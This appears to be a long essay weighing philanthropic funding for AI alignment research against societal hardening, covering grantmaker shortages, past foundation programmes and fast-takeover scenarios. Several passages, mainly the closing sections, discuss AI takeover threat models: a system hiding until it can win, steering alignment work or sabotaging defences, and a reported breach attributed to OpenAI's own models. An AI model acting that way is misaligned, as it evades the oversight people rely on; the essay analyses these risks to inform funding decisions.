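Anyone who cites corporate security budgets as evidence that hardening isn't neglected must also count AI companies' alignment research when judging whether alignment is neglected. Nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on it. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI says it invests heavily in alignment and safety research, but the only figure it announced there was $7.5 million for outside researchers. That money went to the Alignment Project, an international fund led by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The fund has £27 million and a first group of 60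 projects, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

Safety effort varies widely between companies. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* reports that xAI and DeepSeek had almost no safety staff. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised $3 billion and had an estimated 50 employees. Counting all of its money as alignment spending would more than double the field's total, but counting none would ignore the company's stated purpose, which is to build a safe superintelligence. The company publishes almost nothing, so outsiders can't tell how much of its money goes to alignment.

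Corporate alignment work should count only to the extent that it helps prevent an AI takeover, just as a bank's security spending should count only to the extent that it also protects against AI. Companies need models that follow instructions, because customers won't pay for ones that don't, and some of the work on this would also help prevent a takeover. But a company has less reason to study whether its methods will still work on systems far more capable than the ones it sells, especially if the answer might delay a product.

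Suppose, for illustration, that companies spend $500 million a year on work that helps prevent a takeover, though the true figure could be several times higher. Adding this to what the six funders gave in 2025 nearly doubles the total, so under logarithmic returns it roughly halves the value of another donated dollar. In 2026 it would lower that value by only about a fifth, because donations have grown so much. Premise 4 looks much stronger when the objector leaves this spending out.

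### A shortage of experienced researchers

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, had 35 staff in August 2026 and was offering salaries of up to $503,000. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that it could raise enough money to grow many times larger but couldn't find the people, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). METR mostly tests models rather than aligning them, but it competes with alignment teams for many of the same researchers.

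Philanthropy has clearly supplied plenty of beginners. Fellowships in technical AI safety should produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, more than three times the technical workforce in the 2025 count. Many of these fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. But so few people can supervise newcomers that employers prefer to hire people who can already work alone. Paying for research managers, who can supervise others without being outstanding researchers, would probably help more now than adding another introductory course.

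The largest recent grant went to Resolution, a nonprofit launched in June 2026 to do alignment research. Coefficient gave it $160 million in July, which Berger called Coefficient's "biggest AI technical safety grant yet" (Pirate Wires, 2026). Resolution says the base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well its hiring goes and how much computing power it needs. The field has few experienced people, and Coefficient evidently wasn't sure that Resolution could use the whole sum.

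Resolution's first researchers come from the AI Security Institute's alignment team and the alignment nonprofit Timaeus, and it hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years (Resolution). So at first, the grant mostly moved people between alignment groups. They may well achieve more together and with better computers. Resolution also pays well above the usual rates for nonprofits and universities, which could attract people who would otherwise work on something else, or keep researchers from leaving for AI companies. But when few qualified people are available, some of each extra dollar goes to raising the pay of those already in the field.

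Some hardening isn't limited by a shortage of specialists. A donor who doubles an order for respirators gets about twice as many, because manufacturers can hire ordinary factory workers. But Chaver found that AI-specific cyber defence has a similar shortage of experienced engineers to alignment research. So for a donor with a lot of money and little access to experts, premise 5 is a reason to buy pandemic equipment before funding alignment research or AI security.

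### A shortage of people to give the money away

Two grantmakers argue that the most serious shortage is of grantmakers. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants, though he calls this a 20-minute, low-confidence estimate. If they handled the six funders' $1.75 billion, each would be responsible for $29 million to $58 million a year. When he worked at Coefficient, he regularly saw proposals that seemed worth funding fail or wait too long because nobody had time to assess them. Muehlhauser says that when Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, the millions that person would have directed usually sit in an account for another year.

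Both were encouraging people to apply for such jobs. Several readers disagreed with Muehlhauser. Abramovitch divided the 1,400 people by roughly 50 grantmakers and got 28 people, or about three organisations, per grantmaker, which he thought was a light workload. Many grants also renew funding for groups that funders already know well. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that the slowest part of the job is creating new organisations, which involves working out what is missing, finding a founder and helping the project start. Abramovitch wasn't persuaded, and argued that if money is plentiful and projects are scarce, some grantmakers should leave and run projects themselves.

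The writer Scott Alexander asked why Coefficient needed more staff when he could name five organisations that could each use another $10 million well. Muehlhauser answered that some organisations want to depend less on Coefficient, that some extra spending would be useful but wouldn't meet Coefficient's standard, and that other requests were waiting for someone to review them. One of Alexander's five was METR, whose founder said less than three months later that it could already raise the money it needed.

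When proposals wait in a queue because there are too few grantmakers, applicants can't easily tell this from a shortage of money. Donors who can judge projects themselves can fund good work that a larger funder hasn't had time to read. If the larger funder would have reached it a year later, the donor has paid for an extra year of work. When donors can't judge projects and give to an overloaded adviser instead, additional money may have no effect for some time.

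The shortage of grantmakers is no reason to prefer alignment to hardening, because hardening needs them too. Coefficient's biosecurity team was hiring at the same time, and Muehlhauser mentions information security among the subjects his own staff need to understand.

### Where money is still short

Some good projects do lack money, particularly when the main funder can't or won't support them. In October 2025, Coefficient Giving said it could typically find grants for outside donors that were two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grants made by Good Ventures, its main funder. Good Ventures chooses not to support some promising projects and is a poor fit for certain conservative policy groups. A group working on European policy is also more credible if its donors are European.

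Many organisations want Good Ventures to supply only a minority of their income, so a dollar from someone else can unlock roughly one more from Good Ventures. Suppose a project does v units of good per dollar, and the dollar from Good Ventures would otherwise have done 1 unit elsewhere. Subtracting what that dollar would have achieved anyway, as GiveWell does, gives:

net value of the outside dollar = 2v − 1

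If v is 1.5, the outside dollar is worth 2, and if v is 3, it is worth 5. An outside donor can therefore have five times the effect of Good Ventures' marginal grants by funding a project that is only three times as good. Coefficient didn't publish the reasoning behind its range, so matching may explain much of it or only a little.

The claim only weakly supports giving to alignment research. It covers AI safety and security as a whole, and its clearest examples are in policy. Coefficient, which has an interest in attracting other donors, also made the claim before its own AI giving more than doubled. The claim does show that the right donor can still find underfunded work in a growing field. Supporters of hardening make much the same argument about cybersecurity.

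An anonymous commenter on Muehlhauser's post complained that organisations appeal for more people, then tell rejected applicants that there wasn't enough money to take everyone who qualified. If this is common, some training programmes need money, even though the research groups their graduates hope to join mainly lack supervisors.

### Buying research without new staff

If AI systems could do alignment research, donors could buy more of it by paying for computing power. This is central to Resolution's plan. Resolution argues that AI can now make real progress on theoretical problems, and that theory suits automation because researchers have better ways to check its results. Software can check a proof, whereas an AI system that tries to raise a score in an experiment may succeed without solving the problem.

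Resolution's budget leaves room for a lot of computing. If it had 80 staff from the first day, each costing $500,000 a year, two years of staff costs would come to $80 million, half of the possible $160 million. The real cost should be lower because Resolution will take time to hire.

Whether computing power can make up for a shortage of researchers depends on how much checking people still have to do:

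usable results = the smaller of (results that AI produces) and (results that people and software can check)

Suppose ten researchers can together check 500 results a year. If a donor pays for enough computing to produce 5,000, then 4,500 go unchecked, much like the reports now waiting for open-source maintainers. But if software can check nine out of ten results, the researchers can check the remaining 500, and all 5,000 become usable. A donor might therefore do better to pay for checking tools than for more computing power.

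Proof-checking software can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but people still have to decide whether those assumptions describe a real AI system. The researchers would also have to consider whether an AI system might steer the work towards methods that fail to constrain it. And they may find it hard to tell how much their AI systems can do. METR found that abilities useful for AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

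If alignment research can be automated, premise 5 will matter much less, because donors could buy research without first training researchers. That would strengthen the case for giving to alignment, although AI companies could do the same work with far more computing power and models they haven't released. In the displacement formula, v and p would both rise, as they did when AI made it cheaper to find software flaws. Donations would then do the most good by funding questions that companies would rather not pay to answer. For example, one of Resolution's stated aims is to look for evidence that alignment is hard, which a company about to release a more powerful model has little reason to seek.

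## What can philanthropists do that governments and companies cannot?

Governments and companies could do most of what philanthropists do, but they have little reason to pay for some of it, such as criticism of their own policies and products. Past programmes suggest that philanthropy does best when it funds small, early work that a larger institution then uses, and it is a poor permanent substitute for public money.

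### Comparative advantage

A funder has an absolute advantage in a task if it achieves more per dollar than anyone else. It has a comparative advantage if it gives up less of something else to do the task. The two can favour different funders, as in this invented example of what each could produce with $100 million:

| Funder | If it funds only hardening | If it funds only alignment | Hardening given up per unit of alignment |
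|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | 10 units | 5 units | 2 units |
| Government | 8 units | 1 unit | 8 units |

Philanthropy is better at both alignment and hardening. But it gives up only 2 units of hardening for each unit of alignment it produces, while the government gives up 8. Philanthropy therefore has the comparative advantage in alignment, and the government has it in hardening.

Suppose the government and philanthropy each have $100 million and split it equally between hardening and alignment. Together they produce 9 units of hardening and 3 of alignment. If the government moves all its money to hardening, and philanthropy spends $10 million on hardening and $90 million on alignment, they still produce 9 units of hardening, but alignment rises from 3 units to 4.5. An objector can therefore accept that philanthropists are better than governments at hardening and still argue that they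 should fund alignment.

The argument has a hidden assumption that the government does its share. A philanthropist usually can't redirect the government's money, and gets 10 units of hardening or 5 of alignment for $100 million whatever the government does. But the government's spending changes how much those 10 extra units of hardening are worth.

Suppose the first 8 units of hardening are worth 1 each, because they protect the most exposed systems, and later units are worth only 0.3. Each unit of alignment is worth 1. If the government has already supplied the first 8 units of hardening, $100 million from philanthropists adds a value of 3 through hardening or 5 through alignment, so alignment is the better choice. If the government has supplied none, the same money adds 8.6 through hardening and still 5 through alignment. The best plan is then to spend $80 million on hardening and $20 million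 on alignment, for a total value of 9.

A government can fund one part of a field and not another. The US government pays for vaccine development but has not bought reusable respirators for essential workers, so the advice to leave biodefence to the government could be right about vaccines but wrong about respirators.

### What each funder does well

Governments have the most money, and only they can make rules that everyone must obey. A foundation can give DNA suppliers free screening software, but it can't force a reluctant supplier to use it. Governments can also promise to buy millions of doses of a vaccine before it exists, and their intelligence agencies have information about hostile states that foundations won't get.

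Private donors can rarely match that scale. *How philanthropy could help offset Trump cuts to disaster prevention and recovery* (Dimsdale, 2025) notes that philanthropists spent about $600 million worldwide on resilience and climate adaptation in 2023, while disasters cost the United States alone an average of $149 billion a year. Dimsdale concludes that foundations will never be able to pay for disaster-proof buildings on a large scale. He recommends that they evaluate existing projects and study what makes people prepare. In cyber defence, that might mean checking whether free AI credits made any water company harder to break into.

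Companies have the AI models, the engineers who understand them and a direct stake in protecting their own systems. The US and British AI safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in December 2024, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. They needed access that only OpenAI could give.

Philanthropists don't have to win elections or make a profit, so they can back ideas that look odd or may take years to produce results. Coefficient Giving supported Theorem when it was a research nonprofit working on ways to prove that AI-written code is correct. Theorem is now a start-up and worked with Anthropic on the security proofs announced in October 2026.

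Philanthropists can also work across borders. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* pays for unofficial talks that keep rival powers in contact when official diplomacy has stalled. A government involved in the dispute would struggle to host such talks as a neutral party. And philanthropists can pay for independent criticism, which is hard to get from a ministry's contractors or a company's own staff.

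Philanthropists often fail to use their advantage in speed. Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, announced a group of funders for nuclear security in April 2025, and the group awarded its first grants nine months later. By contrast, the AI company Anthropic offered defenders access to its Mythos model on the day it announced the model.

### Foundations as a source of experiments

Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, thinks foundations need a justification, because they give rich people a public role with little accountability and generous tax subsidies. He argues in *Repugnant to the Very Idea of a Democratic Society?* that what he calls discovery can justify them, because foundations can run long-term experiments in social policy and society can learn from the results.

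Marginal Revolution's *Rob Reich on philanthropy and what foundations are good for* (2013) quotes an earlier version of the argument that businesses must satisfy customers and politicians must face voters, so neither can be relied on to take risks that may pay off only much later. Reich also argued there that many separate foundations can support public goods that the government would miss from its own perspective.

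If Reich is right, philanthropists can be useful even when the public budget is huge, because their role is to find out what works and let someone richer expand it. Research on how ordinary people could seal and clean a building during a pandemic fits this role well. Buying respirators for an entire country would fit only if other countries learned something from the purchase.

One of Reich's critics accepts that society needs experiments but denies that rich people have to choose them. Boston Review's *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery* describes tax breaks for foundations as a public matching grant, and proposes spending that money through a contest open to anyone, with a jury or lottery picking the winners. The sums could be large, since *Gilded Giving 2026* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2026) puts the public subsidy at up to 73 cents of every dollar an ultra-wealthy American gives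 to charity.

This is a good objection to the tax rules, but it is less useful to someone deciding where to donate today, because no such contest exists. A donor could still apply the idea by inviting proposals from anyone and letting outsiders choose among them.

The education historian Diane Ravitch doubted that the largest foundations were still experimenting. In *Funding Conventional Wisdom* (Ravitch, 2013), she complained that the three biggest education funders all backed similar projects, and that they looked for people to carry out the funders' ideas instead of responding to other people's.

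AI safety is vulnerable to the same criticism, because Coefficient Giving is likely to provide more than half of the six main funders' total giving in 2026. Coefficient admits that it made a mistake by acting slowly on its view that AI progress had made technical safety research more valuable, and it was glad that a smaller fund had paid for some of that work in the meantime. A new donor who copies Coefficient's grants would add money without making the field less exposed to Coefficient's mistakes.

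### Building a field of experts

The Hewlett Foundation's cyber policy programme, which ran from 2014 to 2023, tested whether a donor could be useful in a field where governments and companies already spent heavily. Informing Change's *Hewlett Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation* (2023) puts the total at $163.6 million, nearly all of it in 344 grants. Hewlett thought the existing spending was reactive and lacked a clear plan, and that hardly anyone understood both the technology and the policy.

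Hewlett therefore paid to train and employ such people, and left others to pay for firewalls. It began with $15 million each for MIT, Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley, which together received more than a quarter of the money. It later made larger and longer grants to a few think tanks, and helped journalists learn to cover the subject.

Enrolment in cyber programmes rose at the universities Hewlett funded, and other universities started their own. Many of the people the evaluators interviewed expected the university centres to survive Hewlett's departure, but they were less sure about the think tanks. Employers' demand for cyber policy graduates was still low.

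The evaluation can't show how much of this Hewlett caused, because Hewlett commissioned it and the evaluators relied largely on interviews with the foundation's staff, its grantees and other funders. Hewlett itself says in *Marking the end of the Cyber Initiative* that its grants both created the rising interest in cyber policy and benefited from it.

Some interviewees thought that Hewlett's large early grants had discouraged other funders by making their money seem unnecessary. If a $15 million grant discourages $5 million from others, the field gains only $10 million, and it has fewer funders left when the first donor leaves. These interviewees thought Hewlett should have approached other funders as partners from the start. That might not have worked, because few foundations like to risk money on results that are uncertain and hard to measure.

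Hewlett left the field on schedule, then returned less than three years later, after AI had changed the threat. A planned exit gives grantees time to prepare, but nobody can choose the right date ten years ahead when the field changes this fast.

### When a major donor leaves

Nuclear security shows that a large public budget can do little to make up for lost private funding. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, estimated that the MacArthur Foundation gave about $15 million a year, roughly a third of all philanthropic spending on nuclear issues. The US government was spending $63.4 billion a year, more than 1,300 times as much as all philanthropists combined. Toma argued that narrow national interests drive government spending, and that governments able to start a nuclear war need a check from outside.

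The MacArthur Foundation announced in 2021 that it would leave the nuclear field. In 2015 it had set a goal of ending the production of weapons-usable nuclear material and eliminating stockpiles by 2025, but its board could no longer see a way to get there, according to the Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*. The foundation then spent roughly $30 million over three years to reduce the harm from its departure.

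Of that, $12.8 million went to ten organisations that the rest of the field depended on. MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) reports that nearly half of them found some replacement funding before the money ended, but most still worried that they couldn't continue as before.

Toma had expected a shortfall of only about $5 million a year, partly because Longview planned to give around $10 million. But Carnegie Corporation of New York was still appealing for help in 2025, when it reported in *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* that support had dwindled and announced up to $10.2 million from several funders.

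The Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers received nearly 500 applications in its first call for proposals and made 12 grants worth $5.44 million, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). Longview Philanthropy says the proposals the consortium found promising totaled more than $68 million, so the grants covered about 8% of that amount.

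MacArthur's exit explains only part of the decline. *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a forecasting question based on a database of grants, lists $83.7 million for 2018 and $33.5 million for 2020, a 60% fall before MacArthur announced its exit. Large multi-year grants can make these annual totals fluctuate.

MacArthur's board had concluded that its main strategy was failing to achieve one very ambitious goal, so perhaps some of the lost work wasn't worth replacing. But the board also acknowledged significant evidence that grantees had made a difference elsewhere in nuclear policy.

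This history counts against premise 3, that other funders would pay anyway, at least for work that advises or criticises governments. The US government had little reason to take over funding for outside critics. Other foundations shared MacArthur's aims but replaced its money slowly and incompletely.

### Tests that governments adopted

Philanthropy had a much quicker success with tests of AI models' hacking skills. Good Ventures' *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark* records a July 2024 grant of $2,937,000 that Coefficient had recommended. A month later, Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) released *Cybench*, a set of 40 tasks from professional hacking contests that anyone could use to test an AI model. Jasper, who helped build Cybench, says the US and British institutes used it in testing o1 that December.

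Each party did something the others couldn't easily do. A donor paid for a test that no company had much reason to make public, university researchers designed it, OpenAI supplied an unreleased model, and the institutes of two governments ran it. The institutes took up the work within five months of the grant, whereas DNA screening took nearly 21 years to go from a government advisory board to a strong federal rule.

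The grant's effect is less clear. Building 40 tasks and writing a paper takes more than a month, so the team must have done much of the work before the official award date. Coefficient may have promised the money earlier, or Stanford may have been building the test anyway. Stanford Law School's *AI Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins Cybersecurity Prize* describes a collaboration between two research centres at the university, and they could probably have produced some version of the test without this donor. If so, the grant mainly paid for improvements and later work.

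Cybench also quickly became too easy. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced less than 20 months after the test appeared, solved all 35 tasks Anthropic gave it. *Section 3*, a summary of Anthropic's results, adds that Claude Opus 4.6 also had a perfect score and that Anthropic no longer finds the test informative enough. Other tests have the same problem. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) cites a warning from Stanford that evaluations meant to challenge models for years are now mastered in months.

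The US and British institutes have since used newer tests. CAISI, as the US institute is now called, reports that their 2026 tests of the Chinese model Kimi K3 included ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack.

A donor who wants governments to have good public tests therefore has to keep paying for new ones, which is affordable. Coefficient, under its former name Open Philanthropy, also reported granting about $2.1 million to New York University for hacking tests. Funding a test at that price every year would cost about 0.2% of what Coefficient expects to give to AI safety in 2026. But governments now rely on such tests, so they could reasonably pay for them too.

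### Covering for public cuts

A donor who fills a gap left by a budget cut may make it easier for politicians to leave the cut in place. *Can Philanthropy Save Public Science?*, an essay from the science policy centre CSPO, distinguishes giving that strengthens public institutions from giving that fills a temporary gap, and warns that temporary help can lead to permanent dependence. Its example is Bangladesh, where nongovernmental organisations stepped in for a weak state in the 1970s and 1980s. According to the essay, some of them eventually replaced public services, and the public sector never truly recovered. The essay acknowledges that the United States is very different.

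Donors are under pressure to fill funding gaps. Collins and colleagues cite a survey in which 69% of American nonprofits reported cuts in public or private funding in 2025, and they treat replacing lost federal money as a form of solidarity. Foundations hold $1.8 trillion, according to *We're researchers tracking the nonprofit crisis. Philanthropy's response is not enough* (Smith Arrillaga, 2026).

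With that much money, foundations could in theory pay for CISA, the US civilian cyber defence agency, whose $2.6 billion budget for 2026 is about 0.14% of their assets. But the six main funders of AI safety expect to give about $1.75 billion in total. Replacing the $0.3 billion that CISA lost between 2025 and 2026 would take roughly a sixth of their giving every year, and would only restore work that taxpayers funded until recently.

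Short-term help makes more sense when skilled people would otherwise leave for good. Physics Today (2026) reports that the Kavli Foundation is increasing its fellowships from 5 to as many as 20 for researchers whose work has been interrupted. A donor who wants to harden society could similarly pay some of CISA's former advisers to keep helping small water companies for a year.

Such a grant would be less likely to serve as an excuse for the cut if the donor announced an end date and published what the advisers found, so Congress could see what it had stopped paying for. Paying the advisers through a nonprofit would also be safer than giving the money to CISA, since the studies of health aid found that aid displaced government spending only when it passed through a government's own accounts.

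### Projects that nobody takes over

Only some defences keep working after their funding ends. A stored respirator still works long afterwards, but a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens is useless soon after its staff stop being paid. When Hewlett's grants end, the university centres it funded can draw on their universities' budgets, but the think tanks have to find another donor.

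The chance that a government will take over a service from a donor matters most when the service is slow to start. Suppose a donor pays for three years of a monitoring service that does 2 units of good a year, which gives 6 units. If a government then runs it for ten years, it does another 20 units, minus perhaps 5 that the public money would have done elsewhere, for a net gain of 15. With a 30% chance of government adoption, the grant is worth 6 + 0.3 × 15 = 10.5 units. With a 5% chance it is worth 6.75, which may still be good value.

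Suppose the first two years are spent hiring staff and installing equipment, so the donor's own money yields only 2 units. The grant is then worth 6.5 units if there is a 30% chance that a public office later takes over the project, but only 2.75 if that chance is 5%. Before funding such a project, a donor should know which office might take it over and what evidence that office would want.

The MacArthur Foundation ended its nuclear programme earlier than it originally intended, and the staff who closed it drew a similar lesson. They advised funders to make a concrete exit plan at the start of a programme and to be clear with grantees about it.

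### Donors with a stake in AI companies

Philanthropists are well placed to pay for criticism of AI companies, but many of the largest donors to AI safety, including Coefficient's main donors and the OpenAI Foundation, have had a financial stake in those companies.

Hardening raises its own conflict of interest. When a donor protects a water company against AI-assisted attacks, the company's customers benefit, but so do AI companies, which face less pressure to prevent misuse or pay for the damage. A donor who owns shares in an AI company may therefore find hardening more attractive than, say, a campaign to make AI companies liable for harm. The water company is just as safe whatever the donor's motives, but if shareholders supply most of the money, they may fund too much hardening compared with regulation, even if they all act in good faith.

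Funding from one AI company's shareholders can also make criticism of another easier to dismiss. Anyone who disliked Redwood Research's findings on the Hugging Face breach could point out that the main donors behind its grant from Coefficient had backed Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, though this wouldn't show that the findings were wrong.

The usual remedy for relying on one funder is to have several, which many groups that Coefficient Giving supports already prefer. But having five donors provides less independence if they all own AI shares. CSPO recommends disclosing who paid for a research agenda and who chose its questions, which at least lets readers judge for themselves.

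Different donors are also best placed to fund different work. AI shareholders can fund pandemic equipment, because a respirator works equally well whoever buys it. But an audit of an AI company is much less useful if people don't trust whoever paid for it. Donors who made their money outside AI are scarcer, and their money does the most good when it funds audits, investigations and policy work that AI shareholders can't fund credibly.

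## Does the argument change if an AI takeover could come fast?

A fast takeover, in which an AI system gains decisive power within days to months, would make hardening less likely to work. It would also give governments and companies less time to pay for hardening, so a donor's money would replace less of what they would have spent themselves. These effects partly offset each other. The case for hardening is strongest for defences that are finished before a takeover begins.

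### Public money follows visible harm

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill that included a "kill switch", a way to shut down a dangerous model quickly. He revived the idea in September 2026, after incidents involving rogue AI systems caused alarm, as Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*.

Members of Congress also acted after an incident. Two House members proposed the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI identified its own models as the attackers in the Hugging Face breach. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down models that endanger human life or the economy (Rozen's *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (2026)). Four months later it still hadn't passed, and its Democratic sponsor, Ted Lieu, wanted a vote before the newly elected Congress takes over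 (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026)).

Laws take time to pass, and often more time to implement. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025) notes that the CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chip factories, took more than a year to get through Congress, and that a federal rule typically takes two to three years from proposal to final implementation. AI can change a lot in that time. The length of the software tasks that AI models could complete nearly tripled in the 180 days between President Trump's order for an AI Action Plan and its delivery in July 2025. Some public money for cyber defence moved faster in 2026, but Britain's package still took 200 days.

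Congress can act quickly in an emergency that everyone can see. The CARES Act, its main response to COVID-19, took slightly over a week from the start of negotiations to the president's signature. An AI system planning a takeover would have reason to hide until it was likely to win, so there might be no visible emergency to prompt a vote. Even if Congress did vote in time, some defenses would take much longer to prepare, since a respirator factory can't be built in a week.

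In its *Q&A* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, expects people to lose control of AI "gradually, and then suddenly". If it is right, governments might pay for some defences during the gradual part, but only those already in place would help in the sudden part.

### Usefulness against neglect

Suppose a donor is choosing between a hardening project designed for a slow transition and one designed for a fast takeover. All the numbers in this table are invented.

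| | Slow transition | Fast takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that hardening matters | 30% | 2% |
| Share of the work that others would fund | 80% | 10% |
| Share left for the donor | 20% | 90% |
| Chance of mattering × share left for the donor | 6% | 1.8% |

The slow-case project is 15 times as good as the fast-case one if the donor considers only each project's chance of mattering. Its advantage falls to about 3 to 1 once the donor subtracts what others would have funded anyway.

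The calculation assumes that money freed by displacement does no good, which understates the value of the slow-case project. If each freed dollar does a quarter as much good as it would have done in the project it came from, the displacement formula gives an advantage of about 6.5 to 1.

The table also gives the two cases equal weight. A donor who ignored displacement would need to be about 94% sure that any takeover would be fast before preferring the fast-case project. If the donor counts displacement, but not the value of freed money, the threshold falls to about 77%. So displacement matters much more to a donor who is fairly confident of a fast takeover than to one who thinks both cases are equally likely.

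The result is sensitive to how much others would pay in a slow transition. If they would fund 94% of the work instead of 80%, the two projects are equally good. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk, suspects they would do much less. In the comments on Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), he pointed out that even after COVID-19, governments did not shut down laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invest heavily in defences ahead of the next threat.

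Yudkowsky meant this as a reason for pessimism, but it is also a reason for donors to fund defences for a slow transition. If others would pay for only 40% of the work, the slow-case project scores 18%, ten times the fast-case project's score. Anthropic offered defenders credits when it announced Mythos, which is evidence against his view in cyber defence, but the lack of respirator stockpiles supports it in biodefence.

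Some defences don't require choosing between preparing for an early takeover and preparing for a later one. A respirator bought this year would be available in either case, whereas a ten-year programme to replace old software at water companies would have barely started if a takeover came next year.

### Hardening against a superintelligent attacker

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would say that even 2% is too generous. They argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that an AI far more capable than people would defeat them, probably by means nobody had foreseen, and defenders can only strengthen the weak points they know about.

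This is a serious argument against spending on hardening for that scenario, but it doesn't support funding alignment research instead. Yudkowsky and Soares think researchers are nowhere near able to align such a system, and they want governments to agree to stop anyone from building one. A donor who fully accepts their view should therefore fund efforts to reach that agreement. An objector who wants more money for alignment has to believe the problem is easier than Yudkowsky and Soares think it is.

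Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, defends hardening in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, is a scenario in which an AI system wins its makers' trust and eventually kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the attacker extraordinary technology but leaves the defenders with roughly what they have now. He argues that if the strongest AI could turn forests and fields into factories by 2030, the second strongest could fit buildings with sensors, germ-killing lamps and filters. He doesn't expect the defenders to win outright, but thinks defences are worth having even if they achieve much less.

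Kokotajlo replied that there may be no friendly AI close enough behind to help. He thinks defenders whose AI was six months behind would probably lose. Tom Davidson, another commenter, thought six months might not matter much, because an attacker would also need years to build large-scale physical infrastructure. Abram Demski raised the more basic problem that all the new defensive technology in the scenario comes from AI, and the best AI systems are on the same side. They could fail to develop a defence that threatened their plans, or produce a poor version of it.

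Demski's argument is a good reason to buy defences early. It applies to lamps and filters that an advanced AI would design in 2029, but barely applies to respirators already in a warehouse. It also points to a weakness in 2026's cyber defence funding, most of which came as credits for AI models. A properly repaired software flaw stays repaired, but a water company that relies on an AI model to monitor its network is only as safe as that model.

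Founders Pledge expresses the benefit of hardening as a higher "takeover threshold", the point at which an AI system has enough capabilities to disempower humanity. A simple formula shows what a higher threshold is worth at different speeds. Let d be the time AI takes to double in capability, and r the factor by which hardening multiplies the capability needed for a takeover:

delay = d × log₂ r

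If hardening doubles the capability an AI needs to take over, it delays a takeover by the time AI capability takes to double. That is six months if capability doubles every six months, but a week if it doubles every week. This is only a sketch, because capability isn't really a single number, but it shows why the same defences provide less delay in a fast takeover.

A week would still be valuable if people could use it to shut the system down. Preparing for a shutdown is the part of resilience most specific to AI. It includes emergency plans, ways to cut off the system's computing power, and protection for the officials who would have to make the decision.

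### Emergency plans

Founders Pledge argues that preparing for a dangerous system after its release may be easier than preventing the release, partly because it can build on existing ways of managing crises. There is plenty of preparation left to do. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when losing control of an AI should trigger an emergency response, and no agreed set of warning signs among governments and AI companies.

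Founders Pledge gave $156,770 to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, to study how the US government could detect and respond to dangerous AI. Founders Pledge's *Center for a New American Security's project on threat detection and response* calls this "active" grantmaking, meaning that the funder helped start the project instead of choosing it from applications.

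The main product was *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, which CNAS published in November 2025. Egan and colleagues recommend written plans for which legal powers the government could use in different AI emergencies. They also want regular exercises with AI companies, talks with China about responding to incidents, and a board that could force companies to hand over information after an accident. A similar board for cyberattacks had completed only three major investigations when the Trump administration dismissed its members in early 2025.

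The Hugging Face breach eight months later was the kind of incident such a board would investigate. OpenAI brought in outside investigators itself, so it had a say in who investigated it. This suggests the recommendation was sensible, but it isn't evidence that the grant changed policy. The kill switch bill isn't either, because the breach is a much more obvious cause of it. Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report* (2025) highlights a different grant to CNAS, $250,000 for talks among experts from the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and doesn't discuss what the earlier one achieved.

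CNAS might also have done some of this work without the $156,770 grant. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, recommended about 33 times as much, $5.1 million over three years, for CNAS's work on AI policy. Still, a general programme on AI policy wouldn't necessarily have covered emergency response, and the smaller grant is a low price for a detailed plan if even one agency uses it.

More money for the same fund might not have produced more plans straight away. Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund received $8.3 million in 2025 but granted only about $1.7 million. It had $7.5 million available on 3 December that year and planned to spend most of it over the following quarters. Any money added then would have gone unspent until the fund's staff found projects for it.

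Other philanthropists are paying for related work. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation is funding research on loss of control at the Institute for Security and Technology. The institute had run a simulated AI crisis, after which one participant complained that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events (Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown*). It has since published *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), which covers the warning signs. Founders Pledge and six of its members also gave $550,000 to help launch Global Shield, which has pressed the US government to carry out a law on planning for global catastrophes.

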